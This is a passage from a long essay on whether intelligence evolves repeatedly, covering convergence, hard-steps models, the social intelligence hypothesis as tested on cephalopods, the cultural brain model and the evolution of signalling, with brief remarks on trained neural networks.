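But even if each human trait has evolved several times, they won't necessarily all appear in the same animal. Leaf-cutter ants farm fungus but have tiny brains, and dolphins have large brains but no hands. Powell told Carroll that people often treat traits that happened to come together on Earth as a single thing that evolution could repeat, which she calls the bundling fallacy. Conway Morris's argument needs a reason for the traits to come together, such as each making the next more useful.

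Rolston also doubts the inevitability because convergence alone doesn't lead towards greater complexity. Plants, for example, have repeatedly evolved leaves with serrated edges. Some of the largest changes happened when a part took on a new job, or when one organism came to live inside another. The energy-producing parts of our cells, for instance, were once free-living bacteria. Such events allowed evolution to produce things it couldn't have produced before. Nobody could have predicted those things from the microbes that existed at the time, even if the possibility was there all along, as Conway Morris can say.

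### Shared ancestry and independent trials

The astronomer Frank Drake, who carried out the first radio search for alien intelligence in 1960, thought that the fossil record showed steady growth in brain size. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues that this trend is largely an illusion. Researchers often measure relative brain size by the *encephalisation quotient*, which is brain weight divided by body weight raised to a power of about 2/3 or 3/4, scaled so that the average living mammal scores 1. Humans score about 8. Anyone who picks the species with the highest score and traces its ancestry will find lower scores further back, because the highest score must have risen from lower ones.

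Lineweaver compares the growth of brains in the human lineage to the growth of noses in the elephant lineage. Elephants' ancestors evolved longer and longer noses, but we don't infer that evolution favours long noses in general. Most of the groups that branched off from the human lineage kept about the same relative brain size afterwards.

Birds are one exception. According to Lineweaver, the common ancestor of birds and humans lived about 310 million years ago and scored below 0.1 for relative brain size, while birds now score about 0.8. Relative brain size also rose in dolphins and in the group that includes carnivores and hoofed mammals. Drake would count these as separate cases of the same trend.

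Lineweaver replies that birds and humans are hardly separate lineages. Life on Earth is about 4,000 million years old, and their histories have been separate for only the last 310 million, or about 8% of that time. Before that they had the same ancestors, from which they inherited the same genes for building a head, and this limited how they could respond to a new problem. He compares those genes to a limited set of switches. If two lineages flip the same switch, we learn about the switches they inherited but very little about life that never had them.

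Biologists call this *parallelism*, the separate evolution of a similar trait through the same inherited genes and ways of development. In strict convergence, a similar trait evolves through different genes and ways of development. The distinction is one of degree. Birds and bats, for example, inherited their front limbs from a four-limbed ancestor and separately evolved them into wings, but a bird's wing has a surface of feathers and a bat's has a surface of skin. The brains of crows and apes are probably also a mixture of parallelism and strict convergence.

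Treating related lineages as independent trials can greatly overstate the chance that complex cognition evolves. Suppose that complex cognition requires an early innovation, such as a nervous system that selection can easily enlarge, and that this innovation arises on only 1 in 100 planets with life. Where it does arise, ten lineages inherit it, and each has a 30% chance of evolving complex cognition. Biologists on one of these planets find complex cognition in three of the ten lineages. If they treat the ten as independent trials of the whole process, they will estimate that a planet with life has a 97% chance of producing complex cognition at least once (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The real chance is 1% of 97%, or slightly less than 1%.

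The ten lineages provide ten trials of the later step but only one of the earlier step. Studying more birds and mammals would therefore improve the biologists' 30% estimate for the later step, but not their 1% estimate for the earlier one.

Lineweaver's percentages exaggerate the problem, though. For most of the history that crows and apes share, their ancestors were single cells. The length of that period matters less than whether anything happened during it that was both unlikely and necessary for intelligence. A shared set of switches also doesn't explain why brains grew in some lineages but stayed much the same in others that inherited the same switches. Something about the lives of certain animals must have favoured larger brains. Crows and apes are therefore good evidence about what selection can do with a vertebrate brain, but much weaker evidence about how often life on a planet evolves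 such a brain.

### Powell's case for recurring minds

Powell thinks Gould was right about a great deal but wrong about minds. In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), published under the name Russell Powell, she argues that evolution produces minds repeatedly, but that the ability to build up culture over generations may be very rare.

She told Carroll that brains evolved separately in three groups: the arthropods (which include insects), the vertebrates, and the cephalopods, such as octopuses. All three include active animals that use vision to navigate and deal with objects. She uses "mind" to mean roughly the ability to combine the senses into a single scene, with objects located in space, and to sort those objects by whether they are dangerous, edible or otherwise important. Bees seem to have a mind in this sense. They can learn to choose things that are the same or different, and can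 then apply a rule they learned with one sense to another, for example by learning it with shapes and using it with smells.

The biologist Ernst Mayr saw almost no convergence among the same animals. In a debate with the astronomer Carl Sagan, which Lineweaver quotes, he counted more than 28 major groups of animals and found intelligence in only one, with the cephalopods as a doubtful second case. Mayr and Powell disagree mostly because Mayr was looking for high intelligence, while Powell includes abilities that a bee has. As with hearing, a looser definition makes the trait more common and the prediction less interesting.

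Powell told Carroll that the principle of natural selection doesn't specify which traits are fitter, and that a stupid animal grazing on plentiful food can do better than a clever one. She therefore doesn't claim that natural selection favours minds everywhere, and her argument has to rest on actual cases of repeated evolution. She insists on sorting these by cause, because only some of them are compatible with Gould's view. Mikhalevich (2023), in *Wonderful Mind*, even sees the study of convergence as support for Gould, because if complex minds appear in animals as distant from us as insects and octopuses, it makes little sense to see evolution as a ladder with humans at the top.

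Shared ancestry is again the weak point, since all three groups may have inherited their nerve cells from one early animal. One reviewer of Powell's book complained that she ignores contrary evidence, and called her argument at best a weak "how possibly" argument, meaning one that shows how something could have happened but not that it had to, or was even likely to. That seems too harsh for the claim that brains became more complex in several lineages on Earth, but it fairly describes the step from there to minds being common in the universe.

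In *What Predictive Brains Inherit*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Gómez-Sena proposes a weaker kind of necessity, which he calls *conditional necessity*. He agrees that evolution could have gone in many directions, but argues that each new way of living creates demands that the descendants of organisms that adopt it have to meet somehow. An organism with many cells needs some way of coordinating them, though not necessarily neurons. An animal that moves in complex ways has to combine information from its senses and compensate for the delays in its own body. Social animals have to deal with others that anticipate their actions.

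On this view, separate lineages should arrive at solutions that do the same work but have different structures. The 2025 findings on bird and mammal forebrains fit that prediction fairly well. Gómez-Sena also anticipates the objection that a "demand" is merely whatever the survivors happened to do. He replies that a real demand rules some things out, and that we can identify it before we look at what evolved. But even if he is right, we can't infer from conditional necessity how many lineages will adopt the way of life that creates the demand, since some, such as plants, never had to solve a hunter's problems.

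### What our own existence tells us

We can't tell how likely intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved here. Whether it evolves on half of all planets with life or on one in a billion, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it did. This is called an *observer selection effect*.

Powell pointed out to Carroll that we could have come from a planet where intelligence evolved only once, so finding it again in other lineages, such as crows, is evidence about how repeatable it is. However, this applies only to what evolved after those lineages separated from ours. Humans could not exist without the features that crows and apes both inherited, so we were bound to find those features in our own past, however rare they are. In the calculation above, every observer in the universe would come from one of the 1 in 100 planets where the early innovation occurred.

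In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried instead to use timing to judge how often intelligence evolves. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, and the Sun will last about 10 billion years in total. Carter compared the Sun's lifetime with the average time intelligence would need to evolve. If that average were much shorter, we should expect humans to have appeared earlier. If the two were about the same, it would be a strange coincidence, since he assumed that biology and the lifetimes of stars are unrelated. He concluded that the average is much longer, so intelligence almost never has time to evolve. On the few planets where it does, it has to appear before the star dies, but it need not appear early.

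Carter explained the long average time by a small number of *hard steps*, each essential and very unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance that n such steps have all happened by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On the rare planets where all n happen in time, the last one happens on average after a fraction n/(n+1) of the available period, which is half for one step, two-thirds for two and 80% for four. Since the Sun is about halfway through its life, Carter suggested one or two hard steps. Later models predict that Earth will become too harsh for most life in another 1 to 1.9 billion years, which would mean that 70–80% of the time has gone. Other researchers have proposed more steps.

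*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) lists the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average and fairly evenly spaced, as the model predicts.

But they reject Carter's assumption that the pace of evolution is independent of changes in the planet's environment. The early Earth may have been unable to support later kinds of life. Animals, for example, need oxygen, and photosynthesis took a very long time to add enough of it to the atmosphere. If each step became possible only when the environment could support it, we could have evolved this late without any step being unlikely.

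Nor does the fact that something happened only once prove that it was improbable. Mills and colleagues describe three other explanations:

- **The evidence has disappeared.** An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures from bacteria around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants and algae had done the same. Only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have found out that it happened twice.
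- **The first to arrive kept others out.** Once one group of bacteria could make oxygen from sunlight, any group that began to evolve the ability later would have had to compete with experts.
- **The first to arrive changed the world.** Life may have begun in an atmosphere with almost no oxygen, and then destroyed those conditions by producing oxygen itself.

The same explanations could apply to humans. Several kinds of early human existed at once, and our ancestors may have driven the others, including the Neanderthals, to extinction. Competition can explain why there is no second species like ours now, but it leaves open Lineweaver's question of who occupied the niche for human-like intelligence during the billions of years before us. To answer that, Mills and colleagues have to rely on slow environmental change, which explains the last step less convincingly than the earlier ones. Low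 oxygen may have delayed the first animals, but animals had been living on land for hundreds of millions of years before human-like intelligence evolved. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved it.

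## The octopus: does intelligence need a social life?

Apes live in groups and corvids live in pairs or groups, so comparing them can't show whether an animal could become intelligent without company. Octopuses are a better test because most of them live alone, give their young little or no care, and sometimes eat each other. Yet they can take the lids off jars, and some carry coconut shells around to hide in. Octopuses and humans last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, long before the last common ancestor of crows and apes.

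### Companions as a problem to solve

The *social intelligence hypothesis* is the claim that intelligence evolved mainly in response to the demands of living with others. The primatologist Alison Jolly argued for it in primates in 1966, and the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey made a similar argument in 1976.

The proposed mechanism is that companions adapt to one another. If some monkeys get better at hiding food, selection favours monkeys that notice when others are hiding something, which then favours still better hiding. Cooperation has a similar effect, because an animal has to choose good partners and avoid cheats, and cheats gain by becoming harder to detect. Cracking a nut doesn't get harder because a monkey has learned to do it, but tricking a rival may, because the rival can learn from being tricked.

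In 1988 Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten used the name *Machiavellian intelligence* for the version that stresses manipulation and deception. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats it as one of two main explanations for the human brain's roughly threefold growth in a few million years, since a contest of this kind can keep reinforcing itself. (The other explanation is the accumulation of culture.)

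Robin Dunbar's *social brain hypothesis*, from the 1990s, made the idea easier to test by predicting that species in larger groups will have larger brains, because their members have more relationships to track. A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 5 has 10 pairs and a group of 50 has 1,225. An animal in the larger group may need to know which of its 49 companions are allies of one another, as well as how it gets along with each of them.

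The names of these versions are more alike than their mechanisms. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes four that theorists have modelled separately: deception among cooperators, coordination within a group, competition between groups, and competition among males for mates. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

### The evidence from mammals and birds

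Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite correlations of 0.48 to 0.61 between these two measures in primates. Squaring those correlations shows that group size could account for 23% to 37% of the variation in relative neocortex size.

The pattern doesn't hold in other mammals. *The evolution of the social brain* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2007) compared 45 species of primates, 69 species of even-toed hoofed mammals, such as deer and antelope, and 86 species of carnivores. Group size was correlated with relative brain size in the primates (p < 0.01), but the hoofed mammals (p = 0.58) and carnivores (p = 0.80) showed no sign of a link.

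Shultz and Dunbar then compared kinds of society instead of group sizes. Among carnivores, hoofed mammals and birds, species that form pair bonds had larger brains for their bodies than species with other social systems. They suggest that living with a lasting partner is more demanding than living in a loose herd, because partners have to coordinate their days and settle conflicts, whereas a herd member can treat each encounter as a new one. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If large groups count as demanding in primates and pairs count as demanding in antelope, a researcher can find some social measure that fits almost any result.

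The anthropologist Alex DeCasien came across this problem among primates. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien describes one study in which monogamous primates had the largest brains and another in which species that live in groups with several males and several females did. In both cases, the researchers claimed that their results supported the social brain hypothesis.

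DeCasien and colleagues (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, re-examined the question using newer family trees. According to Lab Manager's *Why Are Primates Big-Brained?*, they studied more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies. After they controlled for body size and shared ancestry, fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, but group size, social system and mating system did not predict brain size.

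Fruit could lead to larger brains in two ways. It grows in scattered places at certain times and often has a tough skin, so finding and opening it may take more intelligence than eating leaves. It also supplies more energy, which makes a large brain easier to sustain. Shultz and Dunbar had argued that diet matters only in the second way, because it limits how large a brain can grow but doesn't explain why a larger one would be useful. Their distinction is a good one, but it can't explain why the link between brain size and group size disappeared in the larger sample.

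Social and ecological causes are also hard to separate statistically. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) analysed primate behaviour in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* and found that most of the social and ecological variables varied together closely enough to combine into a single measure. If species with complicated societies mostly have complicated diets too, small changes in the sample or the method can change which of the two appears to matter.

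The broadest evidence linking intelligence to social life comes from *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis* (Speechley, Ashton and colleagues, 2024), which combined 584 results from 103 studies of 17 orders of animals. Sociality and cognition were positively linked in comparisons between species, between individuals of one species, and between animals raised in different social conditions. The link was about equally strong whether researchers had measured brains or tested performance.

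Comparisons within a species are especially useful because they avoid many of the differences in diet and anatomy that complicate comparisons between species. Ashton, Thornton and Ridley (2018) report in *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* that Australian magpies from larger groups do better on cognitive tests, and that in some animals, individuals that do better on such tests also reproduce more successfully.

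So social life probably favours intelligence in many mammals and birds. But the hypothesis holds that social life was the *main* pressure, and a positive link with sociality is compatible with a stronger effect of diet. Studies of mammals and birds also can't show that social life is required. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, point out that insects were the only invertebrates in the meta-analysis. They also list some vertebrates that don't fit the hypothesis, such as African mole-rats, whose solitary species have larger brains and more neurons than the social ones.

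### A mollusc without a shell

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are *cephalopods*, a group of molluscs related to snails and clams. An octopus has up to 500 million nerve cells. It can pull a clam open or drill a hole in the shell and inject a toxin, depending on the clam's size and species. In one experiment, octopuses pulled L-shaped food containers out of crevices whichever way the containers were turned, even when the octopuses couldn't see them.

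In *Grow Smart and Die Young*, Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) ask why cephalopods became intelligent. Cephalopods live in simple societies and die young, usually before the age of two and often after reproducing once. Large-brained vertebrates tend to live long enough for the benefits of a large brain to make up for the energy and time spent growing and educating it, but an octopus has only months.

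Amodio and colleagues trace both the octopus's intelligence and its short life to the loss of the shell. About 530 million years ago, a snail-like ancestor began using its shell to float. Arms and a centralised brain probably appeared around the same time. The brain may have evolved because the animal now had limbs to coordinate and open water to navigate. About 275 million years ago, the shell moved inside the body in the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish, and disappeared in the ancestors of octopuses.

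Losing the shell let cephalopods squeeze into new habitats and hunt new prey, but it also made them much easier to eat. When an adult is likely to be eaten soon whatever it does, selection favours reproducing early over building a body that lasts. The same danger favoured camouflage, quick decisions and different responses to different enemies. Young cuttlefish, for example, display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight but flee at once from those that hunt by smell.

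Some good comparative evidence supports the part about lifespan. The nautilus, a cephalopod that kept its shell, lives for up to 20 years and breeds several times. Vampire squid, which live at depths where predators are scarce, also breed more than once.

The part about intelligence is harder to test, but one comparison shows that losing a shell isn't enough to produce a large brain. Several groups of opisthobranchs, which include the sea slugs, lost their shells independently. They too develop quickly and die young, but many defend themselves with poison, and none evolved a large brain. Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, and that selection could then enlarge those brains. As with the bacteria that evolved to use citrate, an earlier change may have determined which solutions selection could reach.

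Amodio and colleagues also note that predators can be as difficult to deal with as companions, since both have interests of their own. The central mechanism of the social intelligence hypothesis works equally well between enemies. An octopus lives without companions, but the animals around it adapt to it. A fish that gets better at spotting camouflage, for example, puts pressure on the octopus to hide better, and neither animal needs a society for this to happen.

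Cephalopods do have some social life. A small male cuttlefish can show courtship colours to a female on one side of his body while displaying female colours to a rival on the other. Mating can be deadly because a partner may eat its mate, and this danger may have favoured quick social judgements. Some octopuses live in clusters of dens, and pairs of the larger Pacific striped octopus have shared dens and food. Because so little is known about the social lives of most species, Amodio and colleagues think it may be too early to judge the social intelligence hypothesis in this group. But cephalopods do seem to lack lasting relationships with individuals, which most versions of the hypothesis depend on.

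### Three routes to a large brain

The *cultural brain* model of Muthukrishna and colleagues shows how a solitary animal could evolve a large brain. They built the model mainly to explain primates and humans, and they did not expect this result.

The model makes three assumptions. A larger brain is costly, because it uses energy and takes time to develop. It can also hold more useful knowledge, such as where to find food or how to avoid a predator. And an animal with more knowledge is more likely to survive or has more offspring. In the simulated version, an animal's risk of dying before it reproduces is

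d = (b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where b is the size of its brain, a is the amount it knows (which can't exceed b), and λ is how much its environment rewards knowledge with survival. An animal with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% risk of dying. If it fills its brain with knowledge and λ is 1, the risk falls to about 9%. In a richer environment, with λ at 2, an animal could have a full brain of size 80 for the same 9% risk. Richer environments can therefore support larger brains.

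Under this formula, a larger brain filled to the same proportion always carries a higher risk, so it needs some other advantage to spread. In the model, that advantage comes through births. Animals that know more than the rest of their group are more likely to reproduce, and groups that know more can grow larger.

An animal can learn alone or by copying another animal. How much it learns alone depends on its own brain. For example, an animal with a brain of size 50 that is 50% efficient at learning alone will acquire about 25 units of knowledge. How much it learns by copying depends on what the other animal knows and how accurate the copying is. With 90% accuracy, it will get about 36 units from a parent that knows 40 but only 9 from a parent that knows 10, so copying is better than learning alone only when the parent already knows enough.

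Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated 50 groups of 10 animals for 200,000 generations, letting brain size and the tendency to learn from others evolve. They repeated this with different environments, mating systems and levels of learning accuracy. Under most conditions the animals continued to learn mainly alone, and some of these populations still evolved large brains by this asocial route.

When copying was accurate enough, some simulated species came to rely on learning from others instead. Larger groups held more knowledge, which supported larger brains and made this kind of learning more worthwhile. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among these species, compared with 0.42 among those that learned mainly alone.

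The third route, which Muthukrishna and colleagues propose for humans, is a runaway version of the second. Knowledge builds up over generations until no individual could discover it alone, and this favours still larger brains to hold it. Populations took this route only under narrow conditions. Those that began as solitary learners needed almost perfect copying. They also did best with a rich environment, ancestors already good at learning alone, and a mating system in which the most knowledgeable animals had only slightly more offspring than the rest.

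### The test on 79 species

Basava, Muthukrishna and colleagues tested the asocial route to large brains in cephalopods. They registered in advance their predictions that brains would be larger in richer and more complex habitats, and that brain size would have a weak, absent or negative link with sociality. They searched 3,933 papers for data on the 79 species with usable measurements of adult brains, about a tenth of all living cephalopods.

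The study treats shallow water and the seafloor as richer than deep or open water because they generally have more food and more varied life. The estimates below control for body size, shared ancestry and how much researchers have studied each species. They are in standard deviations of log brain size, and the depth figures give the change per standard deviation of depth. Given the model and the data, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

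| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seafloor rather than open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Greater maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Living in schools rather than alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| The same, in squid and cuttlefish only (54 species) | −0.24 | −0.76 to 0.25 |

For comparison, the estimate for body size was about 0.75, so the effect of habitat was large, but the estimate for habitat was imprecise. When Basava and colleagues made a separate category for species that live near the bottom or move between the seafloor and open water, the interval for the remaining seafloor species ran from −0.02 to 1.09, which just includes zero.

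The result for sociality is evidence against a large benefit from living in schools, but a small one remains possible. No octopus in the sample lives in schools, so without the last row of the table, the negative estimate might merely reflect a difference between octopuses and squid. However, eleven species that usually live alone but tolerate company had somewhat larger brains (0.37, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.79). Basava and colleagues think this group is too small and too varied to interpret, which seems right, but it is a reason to keep the question open.

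The researchers registered their predictions in advance, so they could not have chosen them to fit the results. The prediction about sociality was still fairly safe, because only a clear positive link would have counted against it. In the original simulations, even the solitary learners had a moderate positive correlation between brain size and group size. The prediction about habitat was riskier, but other ecological theories make it too, so the result supports ecological theories in general more than this particular model.

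Basava and colleagues make no causal claim. A complex habitat may select for larger brains, larger brains may allow a species to move into a complex habitat, or both may be associated with a third trait. Data from living species can't show which explanation is correct.

### Brain size as a measure of intelligence

In LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026), Muthukrishna concludes that intelligence can evolve in more than one way. However, his study measured brains. The researchers had also planned to use the complexity of each species' behaviour, but had too little data for a reliable result.

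Brain volume is a particularly rough measure of intelligence in an octopus. According to Amodio and colleagues, up to 60% of its nerve cells are outside the central brain, many of them in the arms, where they control basic movements without detailed instructions. The brain volumes in the study also include the optic lobes, which process vision. Species on the seafloor could therefore have larger brains because they have to process what they see in cluttered surroundings. Barton and Barrett made a similar argument about primates, attributing much of their brain growth to visual processing. The researchers in the octopus study also measured only one animal for most species.

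Basava and colleagues cite experiments on many species of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted self-control. Brain size relative to the body was only weakly related to it, and group size was not related at all. This casts doubt on relative brain size as a measure, which most of the debate about social brains has used. But the meta-analysis found similar results for brain measurements and for tests of performance, so brain size must have some value as a guide to intelligence.

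Octopus behaviour, along with the evidence from the 79 species, supports the case that intelligence can evolve without lasting companions. As with crows, simple learning might explain some apparent planning, such as carrying coconut shells for later use, and few researchers have tested which mechanism is responsible. But octopuses also behave flexibly, for example by opening unfamiliar containers and adjusting to different predators, so they are a strong counterexample to the idea that flexible behaviour requires a social life.

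### Whether a solitary species could develop technology

A defender of the social hypothesis can reply that the octopus has only modest intelligence. Technology may still require companions, as Kershenbaum's chain of steps implies.

The cultural brain model partly supports the reply. Its runaway route requires animals to learn from one another very accurately, so it isn't open to an octopus, which never learns from its parents. An octopus's discoveries are lost when it dies, so its young can't build on them.

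But the model partly assumes this conclusion. Muthukrishna and colleagues count knowledge as cumulative culture only if an individual would have less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring it alone, which excludes a solitary learner almost by definition. Each simulated animal also has at most two rounds of learning in its life, so the model can't represent a solitary creature that lives for 10,000 years and builds on its own earlier discoveries. Such a creature may be unlikely to evolve, but the simulations provide no evidence either way.

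The octopus can't settle whether intelligence needs a social life, because it is short-lived as well as solitary. Even a very intelligent animal would have trouble inventing metalworking in a two-year life, especially underwater. To separate the effects of a short life from those of a solitary one, we would need a long-lived solitary species with a large brain and good hands, or a short-lived social one. Dolphins have long lives and rich relationships but no metalworking, so those two traits aren't sufficient for it.

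I therefore accept the reply for technology that takes many lifetimes to develop, at least for creatures with lifespans like ours. But the original hypothesis is still much weaker. A social life may be necessary for building a spaceship even if it wasn't the main selection pressure behind problem-solving, memory or flexible behaviour in general.

### Networks trained without companions

The octopus gives us little reason to expect that a network will remain limited in what it can do if it never deals with other agents. In the asocial route, an animal becomes intelligent because its surroundings are complicated and reward what it learns, and a programmer can supply both conditions to a single network. In the model, brains are also limited by the burden they place on the animal, but a network's owners bear that burden for it.

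A network trained without lasting relationships could lack abilities that an animal needs only for them, such as remembering who has returned a favour. Octopuses suggest that problem-solving can develop without much of this, but they don't show what happens when a learner has no opponents. A network trained alone on a fixed set of puzzles is more isolated than any octopus, since the puzzles don't change in response to its successes. If intelligence grows mainly through competition with others that adapt, the network would need rivals but not necessarily lasting relationships. Researchers can provide rivals by training several agents together.

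A language model learns from human text, so in terms of the cultural brain model it is closer to an animal that copies a knowledgeable parent than to one that learns alone. Its training text contains the discoveries of a very social species, whereas an octopus starts life with almost nothing that other octopuses have learned.

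## Signalling games: would every evolved species communicate?

Cuttlefish seem to form no lasting relationships, yet they court one another with displays of colour. Bacteria release chemicals that their neighbours respond to, bees dance to tell their nestmates about food, and many birds and monkeys call when they see a predator. Communication is much more widespread than intelligence, so it looks like one of the safest traits to predict in any evolved intelligence. Mathematical models of signalling, which apply to trained networks as well as to animals, help to explain why communication evolves so readily and when it doesn't.

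### Signals and cues

A predator's height may make prey flee, but it did not evolve to scare them. It is a *cue*, a feature that others respond to but that evolved for other reasons. In *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, Smit (2016) defines a *signal* more strictly, as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of others, evolved because it has that effect, and works because the others evolved to respond to it. A push may meet the first two conditions but not the third, because it can make others fall over without their having evolved a response to it.

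A signal therefore needs matching adaptations in the sender and the receiver, which can evolve one at a time if the signal begins as a cue. A dog has to bare its teeth before it bites. Other dogs that noticed this could get away in time, so selection favoured noticing. Once rivals paid attention to bared teeth, selection favoured dogs that bared them as a threat. Biologists call this process *ritualisation*. Less often, a signal begins when a sender exploits a preference that receivers have for another reason. If female birds look for red things because they eat red seeds, a male with red feathers may attract them.

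The sender and receiver can belong to different species. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* treats the colours and scents of flowers as signals to pollinators.

### A game without agreed meanings

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game to explain how signals could acquire meanings that nobody had agreed on. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

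Suppose there are two equally likely states, two signals (A and B) and two acts. The sender and receiver each have four possible strategies, which makes 16 pairs. The table gives the proportion of rounds in which each pair succeeds.

| Sender | A → act 1, B → act 2 | A → act 2, B → act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → A, state 2 → B | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| State 1 → B, state 2 → A | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
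| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two pairs of strategies always succeed, two always fail and the other twelve succeed half the time. The two successful pairs use opposite codes, and neither code is better. Signal A means "state 1" only if both players happen to treat it that way.

Lewis assumed that rational players would choose a code. Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, instead considers what happens in large populations whose members don't choose at all. The *replicator dynamics* is the standard model of natural selection in such populations:

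dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Wᵢ − W)

where xᵢ is the proportion of the population using strategy i, Wᵢ is that strategy's average payoff and W is the average payoff of the whole population. Strategies that do better than average spread, and the rest decline.

For example, suppose senders are evenly split between the two strategies that distinguish the states, while 60% of receivers use "A → act 1, B → act 2" and 40% use the reverse. Senders who use A for state 1 succeed 60% of the time and the others only 40%, so the first kind spreads. This gives an advantage to the receivers who understand them, and the two changes reinforce each other until everyone uses the same code. If 60% of receivers had started with the reverse strategy, everyone would have ended up using the opposite code. Skyrms reports results by the philosopher Simon Huttegger showing that almost every starting mixture of strategies leads to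 a perfect code in this game.

Individuals can also reach a code by trial and error. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes a learning rule that uses urns of coloured balls. The sender has an urn for each state, which starts with one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, which starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn, does what its colour indicates and puts it back. If the receiver's act is right, each player adds another ball of the same colour to that urn. After one success with signal A in state 1, the sender's urn for that state holds two A balls and one B ball, so its chance of using A there rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

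In the game with two equally likely states, this rule leads to a perfect code with probability 1. The players need no foresight and don't have to know that they are communicating. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains that evolution, learning and rational choice have similar results because in each, the consequences of a behaviour feed back and change the rules that produced it. The pressure to communicate therefore comes from a task environment in which one party knows something, another can act on it, and both benefit if the second acts correctly. Two networks trained by gradient descent can face the same problem.

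### Poor codes and silence

Communication is less certain to evolve when one state is much more common than the other. If state 2 occurs 90% of the time, a receiver that ignores all signals and always does act 2 will succeed 90% of the time. Once receivers ignore signals, senders gain nothing by making them informative. Skyrms reports that some populations end up like this, and that the risk depends on how unequal the states' probabilities are. The risk would also depend on the payoffs if they differed between states. This matters for alarm calls, because predators may be rare but ignoring one can be fatal.

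A little mutation can help because it keeps reintroducing informative senders and attentive receivers. This sometimes lets a code take over, but if the states are unequal enough, the population remains stuck without one.

With three equally likely states, a population can also settle on a code that is only partly informative. Senders might use one signal for state 1 and another for both state 2 and state 3. The receiver then has to guess between states 2 and 3, so communication succeeds two-thirds of the time. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The urn learners have the same difficulty in larger games. Hu and colleagues proved that the learners' success rises on average, but also that they can end up with several signals for one state and one signal for several others. One code in their paper is 80% as efficient as a perfect one.

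Selection can keep a population silent even when everyone would benefit from communicating, if sending signals or attending to them lowers payoffs. In one of Skyrms's examples, state 1 occurs a third of the time. Sending signal 1 lowers the sender's payoff by 0.3, sending signal 2 has no penalty, and attending to signals lowers the receiver's payoff by 0.1. If senders always use signal 2 and receivers always do act 2, each gets a payoff of 0.67. With a good code, each would get 0.9. But a lone sender that starts using signal 1 lowers its own payoff without getting a response, and a lone receiver that starts attending to signals loses 0.1 and learns nothing useful.

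Ritualisation makes this trap less serious in nature. Dogs already spend effort watching each other for signs of a bite before any of them sends a signal. The trap is more serious for signals that have no useful cue to develop from.

### When interests conflict

Lewis's players always want the same outcome, but animals often don't. Smit describes a population in which threats have so far been reliable, so rivals always retreat from them. An animal that threatened every rival, whether or not it was prepared to fight, would win every contest. As its offspring spread, threats would no longer predict an attack.

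The degree of conflict between sender and receiver affects whether they can communicate. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) examines a version of economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's game, in which a single number represents how far the two sides' interests diverge. When that number is too large, no stable arrangement remains in which the sender tells the receiver anything that would change its decision.

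In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a solution to the problem of deception. He argued that a signal is reliable only if it burdens the signaller, an idea he later called the *handicap principle*. A peahen could trust a peacock's train as a sign of health, for instance, because only a healthy male could survive with it. The idea was controversial until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in which honest signals evolve because each increase in the signal harms weak males more than strong ones. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, and most biologists agreed.

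Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports the idea that selection favours efficient signalling, whereas Zahavi claimed that waste itself makes signals honest. Each male in the model puts as much into his signal as his condition makes worthwhile. A strong male has a larger signal because he loses less fitness by producing it.

An honest signal need not harm the animal that sends it. Suppose a parent feeds any chick that begs, and that food is worth 5 units to a hungry chick but only 2 to a well-fed one. The well-fed chick will keep quiet if begging would do it more than 2 units of harm. The hungry chick will beg if begging does it less than 5 units of harm, so the harm could be 4 units, zero, or even negative if begging were somehow good for it. Begging stays honest because of the harm it would do to the well-fed chick, which never suffers that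 harm because it doesn't beg.

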